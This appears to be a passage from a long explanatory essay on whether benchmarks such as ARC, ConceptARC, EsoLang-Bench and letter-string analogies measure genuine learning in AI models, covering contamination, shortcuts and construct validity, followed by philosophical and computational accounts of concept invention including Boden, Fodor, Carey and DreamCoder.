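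The benchmark's makers attribute the failures mainly to a lack of training data. They counted the public projects labelled with each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare. Scarcity may well explain the gap between Python and the other five languages, but not the differences among those five. Of the five, the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has more projects. They also solved a few problems in Shakespeare, the rarest language. Whitespace programs are written in invisible characters, which are probably difficult to put in the right order however many examples a model has seen.

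The models also had to return code without explanation, using at most 32,000 tokens per response. It is unclear whether the best models of late 2026 would do better with more tokens and the freedom to test their programs. Both greatly helped the systems that solved ARC's puzzles and games.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved letter-string problems like this one, and other kinds of analogy, about as well as university students or better. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in language models without special training.

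Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing familiar sequences. Their *Response* (2023) repeated the letter-string test with a made-up alphabet whose first half was *xylkwbfztnjrq*.

In a reordered alphabet where *w* comes after *k*, *xylk* might change to *xylw*. The solver then has to say what *tnjr* changes to. The answer is *tnjq*, but someone who slips back into the ordinary alphabet will write *tnjs*. GPT-3 did much worse on the altered problems, while people could still solve them.

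Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on alphabets with different numbers of letters moved, and on sequences of non-letter symbols. The models' accuracy fell sharply, while people's stayed high. They concluded that the models' ability to make analogies was less general than people's.

Webb and colleagues answered both critiques in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that problems with an unfamiliar alphabet require counting positions in a list, which language models did poorly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it counted reliably and solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

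Lewis and Mitchell partly answered this in the longer account of their work, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked the models which letter came before or after a given letter in each made-up alphabet, and the models were usually right, so not knowing the order was not the whole problem. But finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of several positions while also working out what changed, and the check therefore doesn't rule out the counting explanation.

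The critics established that GPT-3's original scores had depended on the familiar alphabet, but Webb and colleagues showed that a model could still find the relationship when it had help with the counting. Letting GPT-4 use code was not obviously unfair, since people could see the alphabet and run a finger along it. All these scores are now out of date because they come from models released by 2024. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), a November comparison of newer models, still describes the underlying question as open and warns against treating success on letter strings as proof of a general ability.

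### Described or inferred, new or relabelled

The tests differ in whether they state the rules and in how much of the structure is really new.

| Test | How the solver gets the rules | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | Infers them from examples | A little-known real language |
| *LingOly-TOO* | Infers them from examples | The spelling of a real language |
| Kalamang | Reads a grammar with examples | A little-known real language |
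| Camlang | Reads a grammar and dictionary | The vocabulary and the combination of rules |
| *KOR-Bench* | Reads them | Small made-up or altered rules |
| *CL-bench* | Mostly reads them | Made-up or obscure information |
| *EsoLang-Bench* | Reads documentation | The way programs work |
| Letter strings | Reads the alphabet, infers the change | The order of the letters |

Models don't always score higher when a structure is described to them than when they must work it out themselves. Opus 4.8 reached gold-medal level on olympiad problems by inferring rules from examples, while GPT-5.1 solved less than a quarter of the *CL-bench* tasks, where the document states most of what the model needs. The models and the marking differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A plausible reason for the result is that an olympiad problem is short and its author chose every example to be useful, whereas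 the reader of a long document has to find the relevant rules and apply many of them together.

A written description makes failures easier to interpret. A solver who gets the ★ puzzle wrong may have failed to find the rule, or may have found it and made a slip in applying it. If the test states that a★b = 2a + b, a solver who gets it wrong has either misread the rule or made a slip. The olympiad jury gets some of the same benefit by marking explanations separately from answers.

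Relabelling a familiar structure also lets researchers use the original version as a control. They can compare *LingOly-TOO* scores before and after the respelling, as they compared sums in base 10 and base 9. *EsoLang-Bench* lacks this control because its languages are harder to use than Python as well as less familiar.

Relabelling may leave a solver with very little to learn. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 existing invented languages. Some of these borrow most of their vocabulary from natural languages. The Interlingua for "All human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, much of which an English speaker can guess. In Kotava, whose words were invented from scratch, the same sentence begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*. When translating into English, the open-weight models averaged 35.2 on languages with borrowed words and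 14.5 on those with words invented from scratch. Supplying dictionary entries helped more with the invented words.

Programming languages show a similar effect. *EsoLang-Bench* cites an earlier study in which a few examples raised models' accuracy in Pyth, a compressed relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples hardly helped in languages that work completely differently. Models seem to learn a new system much faster when they can translate it into one they know, as people do when they learn Italian after Spanish.

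Novelty is a matter of degree. Even Camlang combines features of real languages, and ★ combines addition with doubling. The less familiar a structure is, the less a solver can rely on translating it into something they know, but the harder it is to tell whether they fail because it is unfamiliar or because it is difficult. The best available substitute for a control is to test the same items on enough people who have a reason to try. In the 2026 olympiad, 255 such people attempted the items, but only one person attempted Camlang's.

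## Can a system score well without learning anything new?

A test-taker might answer 2★6 correctly because it has practised on thousands of similar operations, because it has found a wrong rule that happens to give 10, or because it is running a program into which someone else has already written most of the answer. It would get the same mark in each case without having shown that it learns well. Test designers have a defence against each of these possibilities, but none of the defences works completely.

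### Practice on similar tasks

Even without contamination, a test task may not be new to a system. *Task coverage* means training a system on so many tasks of the same kind that a new one closely resembles one it has already seen. Suppose a developer generates all 1,000 rules of the form pa + qb + r in which p, q and r are whole numbers from 0 to 9, including 2a + b. A model trained on these rules has never seen ★ or its three examples, so there is no contamination, but it only has to recognise which of the 1,000 familiar rules fits the examples.

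*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do the same for grid puzzles. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeats the process. No person has to write the puzzles or mark the solutions, so the loop can run to millions of puzzles. After that, the model may barely need to adapt to a new one.

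A private set protects a test against contamination but not against coverage. Keeping the rule 3a + 4b secret would not help in the example above, because it is also among the 1,000. Similarly, if the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can prepare a model for them by generating variations on the public ones.

### The colours in Gemini 3's reasoning

The ARC organisers believe that something like this has already happened with their grid puzzles. Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025. ARC stores each grid as rows of digits, and a fixed code turns the digits into colours for human viewers. The prompt contained the digits but didn't give the code or mention ARC. Even so, the model matched two digits to the correct colours in its reasoning, which *ARC Prize 2025* quotes: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

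Random guesses of two different colours out of ten would match both digits correctly only once in 90 attempts on average, and nothing in the prompt suggested colours. Gemini 3's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, which is unsurprising because Chollet had published 800 puzzles for developers to use.

The quotation shows that Gemini 3 had come across ARC. It doesn't show that the model had seen a hidden puzzle, that Google had generated practice puzzles, or that knowing the colours raised the score. The organisers wrote that they couldn't tell whether developers had prepared their models for ARC on purpose, or measure how much the preparation helped.

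A simple experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits in the public evaluation puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?, kept the rules the same, and gave the puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

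Some of GPT-5.2's skill therefore depended on the usual digits, although most of it survived the change. ARC training may not fully explain the drop, because training data contains far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, and models may read number tables better as a result. The experiment also can't detect every benefit of practice, because a model trained on thousands of similar rules would still recognise them in the new notation.

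### Making the hidden tasks different

The ARC Prize Foundation responded by making the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas most of ARC-AGI-3's games are hidden. Training on variations of the public games should therefore help less. The foundation also keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. It released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made, to show how little those scores can mean.

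The designers checked that the games also differed from one another by asking whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

Suppose the shortest program for each of two games has 200 lines, for a total of 400. In both games the player pushes blocks around, and the 180 lines that handle this are the same in both programs. The other 20 lines of each program determine what the blocks do when they arrive. A combined program needs the shared lines only once, so it has 180 + 20 + 20 = 220 lines. That is 45% shorter than 400, so the games pass, even though 90% of each program also works for the other game.

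The check is this lenient because a program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one, and the longer of two programs makes up at least half of their total length. If the separate programs are as short as possible, a pair can fail only when those programs are equally long and a program of that length solves both games. People rarely write the shortest possible program, so the check may catch a few more pairs in practice, but it mainly removes near-duplicates.

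It also compares the games only with each other, and the designers have no way to compare them with practice games that a company has generated for itself. The foundation calls this kind of preparation *domain-specific overfitting* and says its official leaderboard will discount it as far as possible. The foundation can refuse software built for the games, but it can't inspect a model's training data.

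### Right answers from unintended rules

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the concept the test was meant to measure. A solver might decide that a★b is 2a + b + a(a − 1)(a − 2)(a − 3). The extra term is 0 whenever a is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so this rule fits all three examples of ★ and also gives 10 for 2★6. It gives 32 instead of 8 for 4★0, but a tester who asks only one question may not discover the error.

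Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) addressed this in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* by testing each concept in many forms. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten grid puzzles for each, with three test inputs per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, it must keep the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, the grid is divided in two, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they differ. A program that can only compare shapes will solve the first puzzle and fail the other two.

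The puzzles were meant to be easy for people. With three attempts at each input, 415 participants averaged 91%, and they scored at least 83% on every concept. Moskvichev and colleagues had removed 67 others who failed very simple puzzles or gave nonsensical explanations. The program that won the 2020 ARC contest averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. The contest program's results were very uneven, with 77% on extending things to the edge of the grid but 23% on copying, as one would expect from a system that depends on having the right hand-written operation.

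By 2025, the best models could match people on these puzzles. Beger and colleagues tested whether the models did so by finding the same rules as people. They gave the 480 test inputs to three reasoning models and asked each model to produce the grid and state its rule in words. They classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong, and did the same for the rules people had written in the 2023 study. When four judges classified a sample separately, pairs of judges agreed about 85% of the time on average.

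In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer with a different rule, which was to find the colours that occurred least often and choose the one with the second-smallest code number. The code numbers are arbitrary, so a person looking at the colours would have no reason to think of this rule, and it could fail if someone recoloured the grid.

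The table gives the results for a single attempt at each input. The models read the grids as digits and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

The difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks. For about 19% of their correct grids, people gave no rule or one too unclear to judge. If all of those grids relied on shortcuts, which is unlikely, the share of people's correct grids that did so would rise to 26%. People also saw coloured pictures, and might have noticed patterns in the digits if given those instead, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues replied that their point didn't depend on the answer, because other researchers had taken high scores on the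 digit version as proof of humanlike abstraction.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. But in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the model's output grid matched its stated rule, even when both were wrong.

Scores can also understate what a model understands. When the models saw pictures instead of digits, they often found the concept but failed to draw the answer. For example, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time but produced the right grid 29% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%.

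### Follow-ups in 2026

For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 by hand and gave them to eight open-weight reasoning models. The models averaged 31% on these and 54% on the original puzzles. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training, which would explain part of the difference. The new puzzles may also be harder. Those about counting, for example, show the count as stripes drawn over the input rather than as separate bars. No group of people took both sets, so nobody knows how much each explanation contributes.

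The results within each puzzle are more informative, because every new puzzle has ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of all inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so it must often have had a rule that worked for some grids but not others, or have made mistakes in applying the right one. A test with a single input per puzzle would give full credit for many of these partial successes.

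Mondorf and colleagues also looked for general concepts inside the models. They recorded a network's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's examples, then compared the recordings from different puzzles. In 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, two puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar activity than two that needed different operations. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the models seem to have general representations of some operations, but the researchers did not show that the models use them to find their answers.

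In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested manipulation with a benchmark in which a model must use the rule of an ordinary ARC puzzle in five ways. The table shows what these would look like for ★.

| Use | Equivalent question about ★ |
|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that calculates a★b |
| Classification | Does 4★1 = 9 follow the rule? |
| Generation | Make up a new example |
| Editing | Correct 2★3 = 8 by changing as little as possible |
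| Inversion | Find two numbers for which a★b = 11 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. But they succeeded at all five uses on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

Part of this fall comes simply from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that succeeded at each use 85% of the time, independently, would succeed at all five on only 44% of the puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell made a fairer comparison with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five uses. Testing each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Much of the failure on the benchmark is therefore ordinary unreliability, which repeating the same question would also reveal. The researchers didn't give the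 five-part test to people, who also make mistakes, and they generally ran the models at low reasoning settings.

The paper claims that models often contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another question about the same puzzle wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer should disagree with a correct program. The figure is above zero only because the researchers counted a program as correct if it worked on the puzzle's original examples. The model also answered each question in a new session, where it couldn't see its program.

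The change in the models' ranking is better evidence that a single score can mislead. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%), but passed all five uses on more of the puzzles (39% against 21%). Anyone choosing between them by the standard score would have picked the model that was worse at using a new rule. Both follow-ups tested earlier or smaller models, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 and its rivals share these weaknesses.

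### Concepts supplied by people

In June 2025, *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, by Guan Wang and colleagues, reported that a network with only 27 million weights scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. The network, from the Singapore company Sapient, had a brain-inspired design in which one part planned slowly while another worked out details quickly. The result attracted wide attention, partly because it seemed to show that this design was a better way to reason.

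The organisers of ARC tested the network on 100 hidden puzzles, where it scored a respectable 32%. They then changed one component at a time to see what the score depended on. The table gives the main results from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary network of the same size replaces the brain-inspired one | Falls by about 5 points or less |
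| The network may revise its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| The network makes up to eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Training covers only the evaluation puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |

The brain-inspired design contributed little. Repeated revision mattered much more, especially during training, and so did the choice of training puzzles. The network had trained on 960 puzzles, including the solved example pairs from the 400 used to evaluate it. The answers to the test inputs stayed hidden, so this wasn't cheating. The organisers called this approach a form of test-time training, similar to CompressARC.

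Each version of a puzzle had its own label. At the test, the network received the label and a new input, but not the solved pairs, and used the label to select which of its learned rules to apply. It therefore couldn't attempt a puzzle it hadn't trained on. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues found the same dependence in the Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on Wang's network (*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, 2025). The Tiny Recursive Model solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles with the right labels and none with blank or random ones.

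That zero is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, because a person who saw only a puzzle's test input, without the solved pairs, would also fail. The network had learned the rules, but it took hours of training to do so and needed more training for every new puzzle. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses this method, training on the evaluation puzzles' solved pairs to allow comparison with the earlier models.

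The designers had also, in effect, supplied the network with the concept that a puzzle's rule survives changes such as rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids. They did this by making up to 1,000 altered versions of each training puzzle. The organisers found this step critical, although 300 versions worked almost as well. The Tiny Recursive Model also answers 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle during the test and takes a vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that its score fell from 40% to 29% without the vote.

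These assumptions may be reasonable to build in. Wang's network is still good evidence that a small system can learn ARC's rules, but it does little to support a brain-inspired design, and nobody could have learned that from the score alone. The best way to guard against this mistake is to test the system with its components removed one by one, which requires access to it. Wang and colleagues had published their code, but companies don't publish the code for their leading models.

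For commercial models on ARC-AGI-3, the organisers rely instead on common test conditions. But the boundary between a model and the software around it can change. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from outside harnesses will be built into the models, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which other researchers first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. The paper also accepts that a company may be running tools behind its service that nobody else can see. Once a strategy is part of the product, any points it gains count towards the model's score. That seems fair if the strategy also helps with other work, but a score on one benchmark can't show whether it does.

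### People practise too

Contestants at the linguistics olympiad prepare by solving old problems, and nobody takes this as a sign that a gold medallist is bad at linguistics. Learning a family of tasks well enough to solve new tasks in it is an ability that a table of stored answers lacks. Even the model trained on all 1,000 rules still has to work out from three examples which one applies.

The people whose results set the baseline for ARC-AGI-3 hadn't prepared for it. According to ARC Prize, they received the same information as the models and didn't know it was an ARC test. But many must have played other video games, so they had some relevant experience too. The difference is that nobody had chosen those games to prepare them for the test, and a person can't practise on a million games.

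A score achieved after practice is therefore still evidence, but of something narrower. A system that has trained on a huge number of grid puzzles and then solves new ones has shown that it can generalise among grid puzzles. The ARC organisers want to measure what Chollet called *developer-aware generalisation*, the broader ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Testing for that means changing the tasks in a way the practice didn't cover. Replacing digits with symbols is a small change of this kind, and moving from puzzles to games was a larger one. Each change stops working once developers know about it and can train for it.

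### What a score predicts

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A reasoning test printed in tiny letters would have poor construct validity, since some people would fail because they couldn't read it. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar argument about ARC, hypothesizing that the puzzles require both perception and reasoning, so a model may fail because it misreads the grid. The picture results from Beger and colleagues support this, since the models correctly stated many rules they couldn't carry out. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 because the standard harness kept discarding its reasoning.

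A valid test should also agree with other tests of the same ability. ARC Prize published results for 13 models between October 7 and November 20, 2026. The models rank in almost the same order on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which is expected because the two tests share a format. Nine of the models also have ARC-AGI-3 scores, and these have a correlation of 0.88 with their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

The correlation of 0.88 is less impressive than it would normally be because it comes almost entirely from a gap between two groups of models. The four models that scored above 91% on the puzzles all scored above 97% on the games. The other five scored between 57.5% and 81.7% on the puzzles and below 6% on the games. Between the two groups, puzzle scores hardly predict game scores. For example, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about equally well on the puzzles but very differently on the games.

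Score differences between the tests have also been poor predictors of lasting limits. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* found that seven systems each scored between 23% and 77% lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, in relative terms. It interpreted this consistent drop as a sign of fundamental limitations in combining rules, and ruled out overfitting because the systems had been tested on hidden puzzles. But testing on hidden puzzles doesn't rule out that the systems had trained on similar tasks. By November, the drop had shrunk to less than 3% for GPT-6.2.

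All of these comparisons stay within the ARC family, but the organisers have made broader claims. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* states that real-world tasks require AI agents to deal with novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt, and that the games reduce these demands to their simplest form. *ARC-AGI-3* states that the first benchmark identified the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and that the second tracked the progress that made AI coding tools successful.

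The claim about reasoning models is fairly persuasive. Language models had done badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years while they improved at most other things, and the first systems to do well on it were an important advance. But this is one event, and the organisers called it a prediction only after it had happened. The claim about coding tools is weaker. AI systems improved at many things during 2025, so scores on almost any benchmark still unsolved at the start of the year would have risen along with the systems' usefulness to programmers. A better test would be to take two models with similar scores in familiar subjects but different scores on ARC, and predict in advance which would cope better with an unfamiliar job.

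Low scores have not been a reliable sign that a model can't handle something new. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which the same model, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. This is only one win, and the model's training data probably included a good deal about the original Slay the Spire, though a person starting the sequel would usually know the original too.

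## Can the invention of a concept be defined?

In every test described so far, the test-taker had to find or use a structure that was already there. A solver who notices that 0★b is always b, and names the idea of a number that changes nothing, has done something that no question required. Testing for this requires first deciding what counts as inventing a concept, which philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to do.

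### New ideas and new rules

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defined creativity as the ability to generate new and valuable ideas. She called an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. A child who works out unaided that 0 is a left identity for ★ is P-creative but not H-creative. Boden thought researchers should concentrate on P-creativity, because every H-creative idea is also P-creative.

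She described three ways of producing new ideas. People can combine familiar ideas, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. They can explore a *conceptual space*, the set of ideas that an accepted style of thinking allows. Or they can transform the space by changing its rules. Her favourite example of transformation is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms form open chains, so exploring the possible chains would not have produced a ring.

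By this standard, the BACON programs of the 1970s and 1980s only explored. They rediscovered laws including Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from numerical data, but their programmers had designed them to search for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest. Boden thought the original scientists' greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe such events at all.

Boden conceded that no sharp line separates exploration from transformation, since even a trivial change of rules allows something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental and whether the result is valuable. She held that science alone can't settle whether a result is valuable, because the standards are partly social.

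Wiggins (2006) tried to make Boden's account exact in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*. The table applies his main symbols to a search for the rule behind ★.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | The universe of all possible concepts | Every rule for joining two numbers |
| R | Constraints that fix the conceptual space | The rule is pa + qb + r, with p, q and r from 0 to 9 |
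| C | The conceptual space, or the part of U that R allows | 1,000 rules |
| T | One creator's method of searching | Try only rules in which r is 0 |
| E | Standards for judging a concept | The rule fits the examples |
| L | The language for writing R, T and E | Algebra and English |

A creative system has seven parts: U, L, R, T, E and two interpreters. One interpreter applies R or E to pick out concepts, and the other uses T to get from the concepts found so far to new ones. C isn't a separate part because it follows from U and R.

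The searcher in the table can find 2a + b by exploring, but it must change its method, T, to find 2a + b + 1, which is also in the space. The rule ab + 1 is outside the space, so reaching it requires a change to R. Boden's account had not separated changes to T from changes to R. Wiggins compared the first to a music student becoming a better harmoniser of Bach chorales, and the second to Kekulé changing what chemists accepted as a molecule.

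Wiggins then pointed out that R and T are expressions in L, so a system can treat L as a new universe and search it in the same way, with constraints on which expressions are allowed, a search method and a standard of value. Transforming a space is therefore the same process as exploring one, but in a space of rules. In the ★ example, the system would search through forms such as pa + qb + r, pab + q and pa² + qb. A new form is worth adopting if it lets the system reach a rule that E rates highly.

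Transformation therefore isn't always the greater achievement. A change to R might add a single dull concept, while a long search of the old space might find a remarkable one. Boden replied that the distinction still holds, because transformation changes the initial rules and exploration doesn't. That is true once someone has written down the initial rules. But if a programmer had put all three forms into R at the start, exploration would have produced the same result, ab + 1. Nobody can write down R for a language model, so there is no agreed way to tell whether it has explored or transformed.

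Accidents cause a further problem. Boden described a team at the University of Sussex that used simulated evolution to design oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. She counted this as a genuine transformation, since nobody had provided for a radio sensor. But Wiggins thought that a creator must be in some sense aware of its rules to transform them, and he put happy accidents in a separate category.

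### What a definition adds

In Wiggins's framework, U contains every possible concept from the start, so a creator can reach concepts but not add any. Logic has a similar difficulty. Suppose a solver defines a left identity for ★ as a number e such that e★b = b for every b. "0 is a left identity for ★" then means "0★b = b for every b", and anyone can replace the new term with its definition wherever it occurs.

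According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions, the traditional account places two requirements on a definition like this. *Eliminability* means that every statement containing the new term has an equivalent in the old language. *Conservativeness* means that any statement in the old language that can be proved with the definition can also be proved without it. Together they imply that a proper definition lets people say things more briefly, but not say or prove anything they couldn't before. So if inventing a concept means adding to what one can express, it can't be done by defining the concept in this way.

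Some ways of introducing a term escape this conclusion. A person can point to an insect on a branch and name it Charlie, even though nothing in their language picked out that insect before. Recursive definitions escape it too. If an ancestor is defined as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, replacing "ancestor" with its definition brings the word back. Logicians have proved that no formula of ordinary first-order logic can define "ancestor" using only "parent". Both requirements also depend on the starting language, so a term that is dispensable in one language may add something new to another.

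### Learning what one can't yet express

In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used a similar argument to conclude that people can't learn most concepts. His argument has three premises. Learning a concept means forming and confirming a hypothesis about what it applies to. A learner can build hypotheses only out of concepts it already has. And most concepts that have a simple word of their own, such as "dog", can't be broken down into other concepts. To form the right hypothesis about "dog", a learner would therefore already need the concept, so it must be innate, and the same would presumably be true of "quark".

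By 2008 Fodor had extended the argument to complex concepts. A learner who tests whether a word applies to things that are "green or triangular" has to be able to think "green or triangular" first. Fodor now held that people acquire concepts through biological processes that don't count as learning, and no longer concluded that concepts are innate.

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, answered this version with the example of a woman learning a Scottish country dance by watching it. She represents the sequence of moves wrongly at first, then watches again and corrects it. She puts the whole sequence together in her mind only after she notices the one move she has been missing. The evidence came before the complete concept, so she didn't need the concept to learn it. This answers the charge of circularity well, but the dancer could already represent every move, so she has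 gained no more than a definition provides.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey accepted that most word-sized concepts have no parts but rejected Fodor's other two premises. She argued, using counting as her main example, that people can learn new basic concepts without building them from old ones.

Infants' core knowledge of objects and number can't represent exactly seven, and neither can words such as "a" and "some", which toddlers also understand. Middle-class American children can recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c". They learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". At some point a child notices that counting a set of three things ends on the word "three". The child then draws an analogy between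 moving one word along the list and adding one object to a set. "Seven" now means exactly seven, because of its place in the list. Carey called this process *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

Steven Piantadosi and colleagues showed in 2012 that a computer could learn the number words the way Fodor described. Their program started with a powerful logic and concepts for sets of one, two, three and four. It considered more than 11,000 hypotheses and went through stages similar to children's. Carey replied that nobody had shown that children have this logic.

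She also cited Alex, an African grey parrot who could name sets of one to six objects. Irene Pepperberg taught him the words for the digits 7 and 8, then taught him that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody had shown him sets that went with the new words. The first time he was asked how many objects were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. With eight, he said "seven" and at once corrected himself. Alex had never learned to count through a list, so Piantadosi's program can't explain what he did, though one parrot is weak evidence about children.

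Carey would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases what children can express if they turn out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers. The dispute therefore depends on what the infant mind contains, and nobody has completed that inventory. The inventory is easier for computers, because a general-purpose programming language can already express every rule that a computer can follow. A program written in such a language never gains expressive power in Fodor's sense, but it can gain the ability to express a rule briefly enough to find it.

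### Names that save symbols

Suppose a 20-symbol pattern occurs five times in a text. Writing it out each time takes 100 symbols. Defining it once takes 20 symbols plus one for its name, and using the name five times takes five more, for a total of about 26. In general, naming a pattern of n symbols that occurs k times saves

nk − (n + k + 1)

symbols. This is positive only when (n − 1)(k − 1) is more than 2. A pattern that occurs once is never worth naming, and a two-symbol pattern has to occur at least four times.

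The savings multiply when definitions use other definitions. If the first of 30 definitions is a single symbol written twice, and each later one is the previous term written twice, the last is only two symbols long but expands to 2³⁰ symbols, or more than a billion. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) found this kind of growth in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. An entry's fully expanded length grew exponentially with the number of layers of definition beneath it, while its written length stayed roughly constant. Nobody could do modern mathematics without definitions, even if logic doesn't require them.

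Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that invents concepts on this principle, an approach known as *library learning*. DreamCoder learns to solve problems by writing programs, and it works in a cycle. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. Then it looks for parts that the programs share and adds them to its library as new operations, choosing the library that minimises

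length of the library + total length of the solutions rewritten with it

Finally, it trains a neural network on old solutions and on practice problems made from the library, so that the next search is faster.

The way programs are written often hides the parts they share. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may have no useful code in common, although both apply an operation to each item. DreamCoder considers equivalent ways of rewriting them, about 10¹⁴ in this example, and finds a version that makes the shared part explicit. It names that part and so reinvents an operation that programmers call *map*.

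On 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. Some of this gain came from the neural network. The effect of the library is clearer in DreamCoder's program for sorting lists, which consists of five calls to library operations. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it there by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Versions of the system that stored whole solutions for reuse, without compressing them, solved fewer problems.

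DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and operations on lists, built operations on vectors, and then found a general form for inverse-square laws that covers gravity and electric force. These inventions were new to DreamCoder but already known to physicists and programmers, so they are only P-creative.

Researchers in logic programming call a similar technique *predicate invention*. A predicate is a property or relation, such as "mother of". Suppose a program is given only "mother of" and "father of" and has to define "great-grandparent of". With only those two relations, it needs eight rules, one for each sequence of three mothers or fathers, and each rule mentions four relations, which makes 32 mentions. But the program can invent the relation "parent of", which it was not given and which holds when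 one person is either the mother or the father of another. Defining this relation takes four mentions, and using it to define "great-grandparent of" takes four more.

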